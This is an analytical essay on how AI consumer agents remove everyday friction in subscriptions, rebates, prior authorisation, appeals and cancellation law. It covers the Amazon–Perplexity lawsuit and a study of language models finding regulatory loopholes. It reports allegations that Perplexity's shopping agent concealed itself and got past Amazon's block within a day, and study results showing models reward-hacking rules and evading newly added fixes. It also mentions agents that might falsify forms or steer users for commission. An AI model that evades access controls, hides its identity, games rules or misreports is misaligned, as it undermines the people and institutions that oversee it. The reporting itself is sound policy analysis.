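A shop that can no longer use search to separate its customers might try to predict what each one will pay. ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) reports that companies that do this secretly could face federal charges under a policy the FTC proposed in August.

Health insurers also save money when people give up. Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they pay for certain drugs or treatments only if the patient's doctor applies for approval first.

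### What happens when a bank card expires

When a bank card expires or goes missing, its owner usually has to give each subscription service the new details. For a short time, doing nothing cancels the subscription instead of renewing it. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used this change to measure how many people were paying for subscriptions they no longer wanted.

Their data came from a large American payment card network and covered about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. They chose accounts whose owners got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up, and followed them for two years. In an ordinary month, a service lost about 2% of its original subscribers. Around the time of the new card, it lost about 8% a month, and one service lost more than 30% in all.

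Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully, which suggests that people had not stopped using the account. Some of them may have wanted to keep the service but been slow to update their details, and this objection is harder to dismiss. About a fifth of all the accounts that dropped a service for at least two months eventually resumed it, and the researchers counted them as lost.

Einav and colleagues then modelled a subscriber who thinks about the subscription in any given month with probability λ and otherwise lets it renew. Their estimates of λ averaged 0.18. If somebody stops wanting a service and doesn't change their mind, the expected number of further payments is

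(1 − λ) ÷ λ,

or about 4.6 when λ is 0.18. At $15 a month, that is $68 for nothing. The same formula gives one extra payment at the service whose subscribers were most attentive, and 21 at the service whose subscribers were least attentive.

Inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would have earned if subscribers had decided afresh every month. The increase ranged from 14% to 230%. At the service with the largest increase, the average subscription would have lasted 3.9 months instead of 14.2 if everyone had paid attention.

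In a second model, where people always pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, the estimated average increase was 120%. The card data can't distinguish the two explanations. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, and cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

An agent that cancels subscriptions on request doesn't help someone who has forgotten the subscription. One that reads card statements and asks its user every month whether they still want each service deals with both the forgetting and the hassle of cancelling. If every subscriber had such an agent, a service whose revenue is 87% higher because of inattention would lose all of that extra revenue, which is nearly half its total. A rule that made people choose again every six months would remove only 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model.

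These figures assume that prices and the number of new subscribers stay the same. The researchers cite a field experiment in which fewer people signed up for a European newspaper when the subscription renewed automatically, so some people evidently expect to forget to cancel. Signing up is less risky for them if an agent will remind them, so sellers may recover some of the lost revenue from additional subscribers.

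### When everyone claims the rebate

The shop in the report's first example sells a television for $800 and refunds $200 to any buyer who sends in a form. Suppose 40 of every 100 buyers send it in. They pay $600, the other 60 pay $800, and the shop receives an average of $720. Suppose also that competition prevents the shop from averaging more than $720, and that it would lose money if it averaged less.

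Agents now start sending in the forms. If P is the price, R the rebate and s the share of buyers who claim, the shop has to keep

P − s × R = $720.

It can do this by cutting the rebate or by raising the price:

| Share who claim | Price stays at $800: rebate | Claimants pay | Others pay | Rebate stays at $200: price | Claimants pay | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $200 | $600 | $800 | $800 | $600 | $800 |
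| 80% | $100 | $700 | $800 | $880 | $680 | $880 |
| 100% | $80 | $720 | – | $920 | $720 | – |

Once everyone claims, everyone pays $720, however the shop words the offer. The 60 buyers who used to forget save $80 each, or $4,800 in total. That money had been lowering the price for the 40 who always filled in the form, and they now pay $120 more each.

While agents are still spreading, some people can end up worse off than before. If 80% of buyers claim and the shop keeps offering its $200 rebate because the figure looks good in advertisements, the remaining 20% pay $880. There would then be four claimants for each person who pays the full price, up from less than one.

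If the shop faced less competition, it might have been keeping some of the unclaimed money as profit, and it would then bear part of the loss. Either way, the careful buyers have a weak claim to their old discount, since it depended on other people's mistakes.

Agents could end retention discounts in the same way. A company can afford to offer a lower price to customers who try to cancel because most customers never try. If every agent threatens to cancel every month, the company has to give the discount to everyone or to no one.

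### Paperwork before a prescription

In 2009, American doctors' practices spent an average of 20.4 staff hours per doctor per week on prior authorisation. Garden-Monheit and Freer, in *Ban Prior Authorization*, argue that prior authorisation began as a narrow way to control costs and has become a way for insurers to profit from denying care. They object that insurers have their own affiliates, including AI companies, decide the requests.

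Appeals give this view some support. Naked Capitalism's *Feds Move to Rein In “Prior Authorization”* (2023) cites data showing that 82% of appeals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people, at least partly overturned the insurer's decision. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower.

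The best evidence on whether the hassle does any good comes from Medicare's drug insurance, which private insurers also run. People with low incomes who don't choose a plan get one at random, and they pay almost nothing for the drugs it covers. Plans differ in which drugs need authorisation. In New York in 2009, six of the nine plans available to this group covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of the six required a form first. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) could therefore compare similar people in the same region and year whose doctors did or did not have to fill in a form for the same drug.

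Prior authorisation reduced the number of people using a drug by 26.9%. About half of those deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took nothing. Overall, it saved $96 a year per person, or 3.6% of drug spending, and added about $10 in paperwork costs.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the missing drugs were worth to patients. If this value is V dollars per person per year, the net gain is

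96 − 10 − V,

which is positive only if V is below $86. The researchers estimated V from how people's use of drugs changed when the price they paid fell to almost nothing. If the forms deterred exactly the people who valued the drugs least, V is about $56, for a net gain of $30. If they deterred people at random, V is about $207, for a net loss of $121. Other versions of the estimate gave lower values. These numbers measure what people would pay, which is a poor guide to medical need among people with little money. The study also looked for effects on health, but the results were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a benefit.

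The hassle cut spending of doubtful value, but nobody knows how much of that spending was wasteful. Taxes fund much of this insurance, so insurers don't simply keep the savings as profit. Companies that make it hard to cancel have no comparable defence.

An AI agent can fill in the form from the patient's records. The effect on the insurer's saving depends on how the form screens patients. The insurer learns about the patient from the answers, and a doctor's willingness to complete the form also suggests that the patient really needs the drug. Brot and colleagues suspect that hassle screens patients better when it comes from asking for relevant information, since in studies of pure hassle, such as the field office closings, it has tended to keep out the wrong people. If most of the $96 saving comes from the information, an honest agent could eliminate most of the $10 in paperwork and leave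 most of the saving intact, but if it comes from doctors' reluctance to fill in the form, most of the saving would disappear. An agent that writes whatever gets approved would make the information useless as well, unless the insurer checks it against medical records.

Easier paperwork could also lead insurers to require it for far more drugs. In the study's simulation of a requirement for every drug, the extra paperwork cost more than it saved, but that result could reverse if forms cost almost nothing to complete and review.

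### Help for customers, and attempts to block it

Before AI agents, hiring someone to recover a few dollars cost more than it was worth. Van Loo argues in *Consumer Agents* that AI makes it worthwhile to delegate the search for even small savings on groceries. Some companies add fees late in checkout, when a buyer has already spent time on the purchase and doesn't want to start again. An agent can go through every seller's checkout and compare the final prices, so buyers who use one no longer have to accept a late fee to avoid starting again.

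Companies such as Rocket Money already sell help with finding and canceling forgotten subscriptions. Rocket Money's advertisements feature people who discovered hundreds of dollars' worth, but these testimonials don't show what a typical customer saves after paying the service's fee. Einav and colleagues point out that companies sell this help by subscription too, so they can also profit from customers who forget they are subscribed.

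Newer agents can also handle the phone calls, as Grok Bot does when it negotiates a bill. As with the council tax appeal, this can make even a small or doubtful refund worth claiming.

Firms have often responded by shutting helpers out. Van Loo describes Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. After it became popular, Twitter ended the app's free access, and the app shut down. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from Perplexity and ChatGPT. Whether or not this is lawful, customers whose agents are blocked have to deal with the hassle themselves again.

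Van Loo wants the law to ensure that helpers can get the data they need, and points to California's 2018 privacy act, which lets people obtain their data in a form they can pass to another company. Van Loo also suggests holding some agents to a higher standard than ordinary sellers, such as a legal duty to act in the user's interest. Users may trust an agent too much or be unable to judge how well it has done. For example, an agent that earned commission from a phone company could recommend staying with that company, and the user would probably never find out.

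Under a long-standing federal law, American cardholders can also dispute a charge with their card issuer, for instance because the goods were defective. The issuer must investigate and may withhold the seller's payment in the meantime. An AI agent could prepare such a dispute in minutes, which would make it harder for sellers to ignore complaints but would also give issuers more weak disputes to investigate.

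### Disputes between bots

A company can also use AI to argue back. Hoffman, in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*, expects an arms race in which customers' bots write legal letters and companies' bots answer them. Many of the arguments would be about the meaning of words such as "timely" and "reasonable" in contracts that nobody read. Hoffman predicts that companies will rewrite their contracts in response, which would shift power slightly towards them without making customers better off.

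Suppose a customer and a company disagree about $100. If each spends $10 on AI to argue about it, they have $80 left to divide. If both then double their spending and neither gains an advantage, they have $60. This spending is wasteful, but without it the customer may give up and the company may keep all $100, even when it is in the wrong. Hoffman's argument is strongest for disputes in which the contract is unclear, and weaker where a company refuses a refund it plainly owes.

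Hoffman also doubts that the customers' new strength will last. AI companies are selling computing power below its long-run price, and when they stop, large firms will be able to afford more of it than their customers. This hardly matters for a single letter, since an appeal like Loosemore's would still cost only £1.20 if the price rose tenfold. It matters more in a dispute with many rounds, because the company can afford to continue for longer.

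Hoffman thinks reputation is unlikely to restrain large companies, since a landlord with 30,000 homes has little reason to care about one tenant's complaint. Hoffman proposes that states require insurers to publish data on denials and appeals, and create an agency to certify limits on hassles such as hold times and the number of clicks needed to cancel. Published results would help show whether AI agents are correcting mistakes or just prolonging disputes, and would let a customer's agent check how hard a company is to leave before the customer signs up.

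### American rules on cancelling

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required businesses to make a subscription at least as easy to cancel as to start. On 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, a federal appeals court struck the rule down solely on procedural grounds, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis.

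The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 with *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice that asked for public comments by 13 April. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* says the notice covers many of the same issues as the earlier rule. The agency may now propose a new rule or specific amendments, or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC launches new rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published a proposal since.

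Until it does, the FTC's own rule on these sales remains the one from 1973. It covers only clubs that announce each new item and send it unless the member declines, and in 2024 the agency's staff estimated that it applied to 25 sellers. The main federal protection for online subscribers is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires sellers to disclose the terms, get the customer's express consent and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. What counts as simple is open to argument, and the FTC has to enforce the Act case by case. The agency has brought subscription cases against Amazon, Uber and others. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter, reports that the FTC and two states sued a contact lens retailer that month, partly for failing to explain properly how to cancel automatic refills.

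Several states and New York City have gone further. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires businesses to let people cancel as easily as they signed up, and through the same medium. Someone who joined in person must also be able to cancel online. Businesses may still offer departing customers a discount, but they can't use it to obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation. The fine is $525 for a first violation and rises to $3,500 for the third. A business must also refund whatever it charged after the customer first tried to cancel. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that supported the rule, estimated that it would save New Yorkers up to $162.5 million and at least 600,000 hours a year. Banks and some other businesses are exempt.

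The City of New York's *NYC’s “Click to Cancel” rule is now in effect* (2026) invites people to report businesses that have made cancelling hard since 1 October. The rule doesn't mention software that cancels for a customer, but a simple cancellation page should also be easier for an agent to use.

Making it easier to cancel helps people who have decided to leave, but Einav and colleagues think most of the extra revenue comes from people who aren't paying attention. The city's rule requires renewal reminders only for subscriptions with a first paid term of at least a year that renew for six months or more, and for those that start with a free gift or trial lasting more than a month. An ordinary monthly subscription, the kind in the card study, can keep renewing without a reminder. An agent that checks its user's card statements could provide one.

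## When the law protects an unwritten limit

New York City's rule forbids gyms from making it harder to leave than to join. Laws that require people to put up with an inconvenience are much rarer. A driver whose car moves itself every two hours has obeyed the parking sign, and a household that lets an agent write its council tax appeal has followed the published procedure, so at most they have broken an unwritten rule.

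The law usually does not protect an unwritten limit. Legal limits normally come from the text of a law or contract, and a rule-maker who wants people to do a task themselves can write that in. DVSA did this when it allowed only learners to book their driving tests. The BOTS Act protects the order of a ticket queue only where the seller enforces it with a technical control. But courts sometimes go beyond the text by considering a rule's purpose or by refusing to help someone who abuses a right.

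### Purpose and abuse

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell some shares that her company owned without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within a week and took the shares herself. This was formally a corporate reorganisation, which the tax code exempted. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the US Supreme Court accepted that she had followed every step but upheld the tax. Because the second company had never had any business to do, the justices concluded that Congress had not meant the exemption to cover the transaction.

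The case would rarely help an office that wants to turn away agents. Gregory's steps had no purpose apart from reducing tax, whereas an appeal written by an agent serves the purpose lawmakers intended, which is to correct a wrong tax band. The agency may have set its staffing on the assumption that paperwork would limit appeals, but limiting them was not the purpose of the procedure.

The self-moving car is a better candidate. If a council could show that it adopted the two-hour limit to keep out all-day parkers, a judge might count eight hours of moving between spaces as all-day parking. But parking rules carry penalties, and judges tend to resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the person who would pay it.

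European courts have a more precise test. In the 1980s the German company Emsland-Stärke exported potato starch to Switzerland, collected a European export subsidy, and had the starch driven straight back. The Court of Justice ruled in 2000 that such a company must repay the subsidy if it had followed the rules without achieving their purpose and had artificially created the conditions for payment in order to gain an advantage. Someone who uses an agent to claim a low-income benefit they are entitled to would easily pass this test, because the money goes where lawmakers intended and the claimant's low income is real.

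Even using a right to bargain for a lower price may be lawful. A German shopper bought two mattresses online in 2014, found them cheaper elsewhere, and offered not to withdraw from the purchase if the seller refunded the difference of about €33. The seller refused, so the shopper withdrew. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the withdrawal in 2016 because buyers don't have to give a reason. It said a withdrawal is abusive only in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer wants to harm the seller. An agent that watched prices for fourteen days after every purchase and made the same offer each time it found a lower price would probably be within its user's rights.

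Other doctrines restrain people who overuse procedures. English courts can stop someone who keeps bringing hopeless claims from starting new ones without permission, and British public bodies can refuse vexatious freedom-of-information requests. These powers work against a single obsessive litigant but not against a surge of filings from many different people. Most of the AI-style complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample came from plaintiffs whose names were new to it. If a thousand households each send one reasonable appeal, they can overwhelm an office without any of them abusing the procedure.

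### Cost as a safeguard

American legal scholars have thought about hidden limits mostly in connection with privacy, because the trouble of finding things out has long protected people.

The leading case is *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A journalist asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Any arrests or convictions might already have been in public files, but those files were held in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Supreme Court let the FBI withhold its compiled record, recognising a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records, which are obscure because few people will take the trouble to put them together.

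The decision comes close to legally protecting an inconvenience, but the justices were interpreting an exemption for unwarranted invasions of privacy that Congress had written into the Freedom of Information Act. They ruled only on what the government must hand over, and did not make anyone liable for going from courthouse to courthouse to collect the records. Where counties have put their files online, an agent could collect them in an afternoon. Loosemore's council tax appeal would depend on a similar search through scattered public records.

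Harry Surden generalised the idea in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). Surden argues that lawmakers often leave behaviour unregulated because physical or technical obstacles already limit it, which gives people something like a right without a law granting it. When technology removes those obstacles, people lose the protection, although no legislature voted to remove it. Surden wants lawmakers to look for such protections and consider replacing them with legal ones.

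Engineers sometimes slow a system down deliberately. In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle describe a stock exchange that sends trades through 38 miles of coiled cable to take away the fastest traders' head start, and a phone that makes people wait longer after repeated wrong passcodes. Both delays work against software as well as people, but a long form works only against people because its designer assumed that a human would fill it in.

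In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Orin Kerr argues that American courts change the constitutional limits on searches when new technology upsets the balance between police and suspects. Cars let smugglers drive off before an officer could get a warrant, so the Supreme Court allowed officers to search cars without one. When technology makes surveillance easier, courts tighten the limits.

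Later cases fit this pattern. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, which would once have taken a team of officers. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy used to be "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's long-term phone location records.

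If judges treated agents in the same way, they might ask more of claimants as claiming became easier. Kerr's theory only modestly supports this, because the constitution's ban on "unreasonable" searches gives judges much more room for interpretation than a law that gives £1,000 to everyone below a certain income. A court would also have to decide which balance to restore. If 60% of entitled people used to claim, lawmakers might have wanted that rate, or they might have wanted to reach the other 40% and failed.

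### The trouble with unwritten limits

People can't obey a limit they have no way of knowing about. A homeowner who reads the council tax rules learns the deadline and the grounds for appeal, but not that the agency is counting on most people to give up. If officials could refuse an appeal because it was too easy to write, nobody would know in advance how much effort was enough.

The officials would also choose whom to refuse. They might start with people who had annoyed the office before, or with anyone whose writing resembled a chatbot's. A homeowner with a good solicitor would be unaffected. Rich people have always paid others to do their paperwork, and courts have not treated that as an abuse.

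Lawmakers can make an open-ended limit safer. Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax, in force since 2013, covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority has to consult an independent panel before applying it. Consulting a panel is workable for elaborate tax schemes, but an office with thousands of small appeals could hardly convene one for each.

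The objection seems decisive for public services, because a legislature that wants fewer appeals can write a limit into the law, where voters can see it. A private business is different because it can usually choose its customers and put its conditions in a contract.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of deliberately hiding the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's allegations that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet within 24 hours that got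 past it. Amazon sued that November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian law. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook shut out another company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

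Perplexity answered that only its users had accessed Amazon. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity had also criticised Amazon for trying to stop shoppers from avoiding its "pervasive advertising". The dispute involves friction because a shopper who goes through Amazon's pages sees advertisements and suggestions on the way to the checkout. These take a little of the shopper's attention and make money for Amazon, and an agent can skip them. Amazon's stated objections concern security and openness, which would be good reasons to control access even if it sold no advertising.

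A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a company suing under the federal law must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal depended on the meaning of "accessed".

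When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, the browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to a brief that the judges found consistent with both sides' accounts. At the hearing, Stockopedia reports, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might instead be handing Perplexity a key, with Perplexity then going in. The judges later decided that the Assistant is a tool and that the person using it is the one who accesses Amazon.

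They also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which civil-liberties groups warned that the same reading would discourage public-interest journalism and research.

The decision is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. The agent's design also matters. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects developers to favour agents that work through the user's browser and device over ones that visit websites from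 the developer's computers.

Amazon may therefore still be able to require shoppers to be human by contract. The usual remedies for breaking a contract, such as closing an account or compensation for a proven loss, are much milder than a criminal conviction. But the contract is with the customer, who may never have read it and has fewer legal resources than the company that built the agent. In comments added to McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. If the user of a tool always counted as the one acting, Ticketmaster might have had to sue the brokers individually.

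MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. The next day, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) writes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how Comet works. The case is back in the district court, and Perplexity's liability is still undecided.

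### A right to use an agent

In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Matt Boulos (2025) argues that the law should not leave this decision to platforms. Boulos says that a few companies control the systems people depend on, and that a loyal agent could restore some balance, for example by filtering a social media feed or comparing flights. Companies can prevent this by banning outside software in their terms. Boulos doubts that existing law can help. Competition law deals with monopolies, but blocking agents is common across the industry. Discrimination law protects particular groups, but a ban on agents affects everyone. Boulos therefore proposes a legal right for people to access their data and the systems they rely on with any tool they choose.

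Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents, so his employer would benefit from such a right. The right would also go well beyond the ACCESS Act, the bill in Congress that the article supports. That bill would require large platforms to build interfaces that agents could use to check and possibly delete personal data, but it wouldn't give shoppers the right to use an agent at checkout.

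Amazon's spokesperson replies that shopping agents, like food-delivery apps, should deal openly with businesses and accept it when one doesn't want to take part. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that the agent can't see passwords.

Amazon asked for agents to identify themselves, but it had also asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether. Shops can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself, so developers have little reason to be open unless shops must accept at least some agents. Shops, in turn, have little reason to accept agents that might be hiding something.

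Boulos's case is most persuasive for sludge, since a gym that blocks agents from its cancellation page protects only itself. The case is weaker where one person's agent takes something from other people. If a right to use any tool extended to public booking sites, DVSA could not have banned the cancellation checkers, and every learner would have needed one to keep up. Amazon's position goes too far the other way, because it would let a shop refuse an agent for skipping advertisements as freely as for leaking passwords. A narrower right to use an agent to cancel, complain or collect a refund would cover much of the sludge without affecting most queues.

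### Loopholes that few people could afford to find

So far the agents have done what the rules plainly allow. They can also look for loopholes, actions that a rule's wording permits but its purpose doesn't. Finding a loophole used to take an expensive specialist, and lawmakers could tolerate one that few people found.

Suppose 10,000 firms could use a gap in a tax rule, with savings spread evenly from zero to £10,000. An adviser charges £9,000 to find the gap and show a firm how to use it. Only the 1,000 firms that would save more than that pay for the advice, and the government loses £9.5 million. Closing the gap would cost honest firms £20 million in extra paperwork, so the government leaves it open. If an AI search costs £100 instead, 9,900 firms use the gap and the loss rises to about £50 million. The government then closes it, and honest firms have to do the extra paperwork.

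*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models find loopholes without being asked. The researchers built 72 simulated settings, each with its own rules. They based 32 on real regulations in which people had found loopholes that institutions later moved to close. They removed the fixes from these rules and kept them as an answer key.

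The model read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. Another AI model translated each plan into actions, worked out their effects in the simulated setting and scored the result. Training then made the first model more likely to write high-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and the first model had to try something else.

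In one setting, travellers scored points for arriving cheaply. The model's plan used "hidden-city" tickets, where a passenger buys a cheaper ticket to somewhere beyond their real destination and gets off at the connection. Under the plan, travellers would take only carry-on luggage and would not link their frequent-flyer accounts to the bookings. This one plan matched nine of the ten fixes in the answer key.

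On average, the trained model found loopholes matching 61% of the real fixes. Three methods that searched without further training matched 43% to 54%. Four other models, trained the same way as the first, matched 46% to 52%.

These figures need some caution because the loopholes are public history, and a model may have remembered some of them instead of working them out. The 20 settings in fictional worlds are a partial check. The trained model found 52% of the loopholes planted in them, while generating many plans with the untrained model found 61%. A version trained only on the real regulations did more than 15 points better than the 52%, so the training may still have taught something general. The comparison between methods hardly matters for how much effort it takes to find loopholes, because every method found at least two-fifths of them in every group of settings.

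Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of economic damage. Their simulator is much simpler than a real institution. An AI judge decided which plans matched which fixes, though it agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The answer key contains only loopholes that somebody had already noticed. They tested none of the leading closed models, which are far more capable than the small open ones in the study, so the results may understate what people can already do.

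Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by up to twenty delayed the model's first loophole but barely changed how many it found overall. In five settings that the researchers ran for 100 rounds, the model kept finding loopholes despite the added rules, and some of its later plans used the same trick while following the wording of the new rule more closely.

Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could run the same search before a rule takes effect, with human experts checking the results. Closing a gap in a law already in force is slower. In a setting based on American drug patents, the first fix the search produced stopped companies from repeatedly delaying a cheaper generic drug by 30 months at a time. Congress had made that fix in 2003, nineteen years after passing the original law.

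## What can replace a lost inconvenience

Lawmakers can take years to close a gap in a law, and an office whose claims quadrupled last month can't wait that long. It can make claiming tiresome again in a way that agents can't bypass, or it can limit claims by other means. The choice depends on whether what applicants give up is wasted or becomes somebody's income, who is excluded, whether the limit will still work as agents improve, and how quickly the office can introduce it.

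| Substitute | Where the cost goes | Who loses out | If agents improve | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | To the office | People short of cash | Still works | Fast, unless the law forbids it |
| Refundable deposit | To the office, from losing claimants only | People who can't spare the money | Still works | Fast |
| Cap per person | Little cost | People with many good claims | Works if the office checks identity | Fast where applicants have accounts |
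| Lottery | Little cost, but places go to people who value them less | The unlucky | Works if the office checks identity | Moderate |
| Attendance in person | Wasted | People who can't travel or take time off | Works against software | Fast where offices exist |
| Direct test of merit | Falls on the office | People the test misjudges | Works if supervised or checked against records | Moderate to slow |
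| Automatic payment | Falls on the budget | People missing from the records | Nothing left to flood | Slow |
| AI in processing | Falls on the office, but little per claim | People whose claims it misjudges | Improves too | Fast for single tasks, slow for whole services |

### A fee or a draw

In the example with 1,000 people and 250 places, agents cut the cost of claiming a place from $150 worth of hassle to $10. If the office adds a $140 fee, claiming costs $150 again and the same 250 people claim. The office collects $35,000, and only the $2,500 spent on agents is lost.

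The office could hold a free draw instead. As before, about 833 people would enter, each with a 30% chance of winning. The winners would value their places at $117 on average, compared with $175 under the fee, because everyone who enters has the same chance, however much they want a place. A third option is a draw with a $40 entry fee, which 500 people would enter.

| Method | Entrants | Average value of a place | Lost to hassle or agents | Office receives | Claimants keep |
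|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 of hassle | 250 | $175 | $37,500 | $0 | $6,250 |
| $140 fee | 250 | $175 | $2,500 | $35,000 | $6,250 |
| $40 fee and a draw | 500 | $150 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $12,500 |
| Free draw | 833 | $117 | $8,333 | $0 | $20,833 |

The fee produces the largest total, but the office receives all of the gain over the hassle. The 1,000 people as a group do better with the free draw unless the office returns the fee money, for example by paying each of them $35 whether or not they claim.

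These totals also measure benefit by willingness to pay, which is a poor measure of need. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people can't spare more than $50, however much they want a place. The $140 fee then attracts only 125 claims. If the office cuts the fee to $90 to fill its 250 places, they all go to the better-off half, while a free draw would divide them about equally between the two halves.

Both methods would still work if agents improved. If claiming took no effort at all, the office could raise the fee to $150. With the free draw, everyone would enter, each with a 25% chance, and the office would still have 250 claims to handle. But a fee has to rise as the hassle falls. A fixed fee, such as the one for filing an American federal case, deters fewer people as writing a complaint gets easier.

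### Deposits

A deposit can discourage weak claims without charging people who turn out to be right. Take the council tax example, in which winning saves £200 and practically all of 1,000 households, with evenly spread chances, appeal once they have agents. Suppose the agency now takes a £50 deposit and refunds it to the winners. A household with a chance p of winning appeals if

200 × p > 50 × (1 − p),

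which means a chance above 20%. The number of appeals falls by 200, and only 20 of those would have won. The old paperwork had kept out 45 households that would have won, and it burdened winners as much as losers.

This works only if people can judge their chances, or have an agent that will judge their chances honestly for them. A household that can't spare £50 for several months may have to drop a good case.

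Deposits work better for stopping people from holding places they won't use. If a restaurant takes a $20 deposit for each table and returns it when the diners arrive, an agent that books four tables and abandons three costs its user $60.

### Australia's attempt at a fee

In 2025, the Australian government tried to let agencies charge for freedom-of-information requests. Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a committee chapter on the bill, puts the likely fee at about A$50. People could still have requested their own personal information for free, and those in financial hardship could have applied for a waiver.

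The fee would have raised little compared with the cost of processing requests. Senator Katy Gallagher told the Australian Senate (2026) that agencies received 43,456 requests in 2024–25 and spent almost A$100 million processing them. About 74% were for personal information, so even if the fee had deterred nobody, the remaining 11,300 or so would have brought in about A$565,000.

The case for the fee therefore depended on deterrence. In 2023–24, eSafety, the country's online-safety regulator, reported a 2,288% rise in requests. Many came from a campaign to divert its resources, mostly through a single website. At A$50 per request, or A$5,000 per hundred, such a campaign would soon become expensive. But the Australian Lawyers Alliance objected that hostile governments and big companies could easily pay, while a small news outlet might need hundreds of requests a year.

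Officials had heard of long, confusing requests written with AI, but agencies don't have to record such requests, so nobody could show how much of the growth was due to AI. The bill passed the lower house in November 2025. The government withdrew it on 5 March 2026 because it lacked support in the Senate, and promised to bring reforms back. Every state and territory except the Australian Capital Territory already charges a fee of between A$30 and A$57.65, so comparing their request numbers since 2022 might show whether a fee of this size deters AI-written requests.

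Some of the bill's critics wanted to reduce the need for requests instead. Senator David Shoebridge proposed a searchable public database of government documents. Others suggested letting people obtain their own records outside the freedom-of-information system, which could remove most requests from that system. Someone would still have to check those records before release, and the average request to the Department of Home Affairs involves about 175 pages.

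### Six applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has capped grant applications. According to NIH (2025), AI tools had enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round. Since the deadline of 25 September 2025, the agency has accepted at most six a year from each lead researcher, apart from some categories such as conference grants.

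NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few people, because few had been submitting more than six applications a year. The limit is well aimed because it doesn't affect the typical applicant and only prevents applications beyond the sixth. It also makes researchers choose their best ideas, as they had to when they could write only a few proposals a year, however quickly AI can now draft them.

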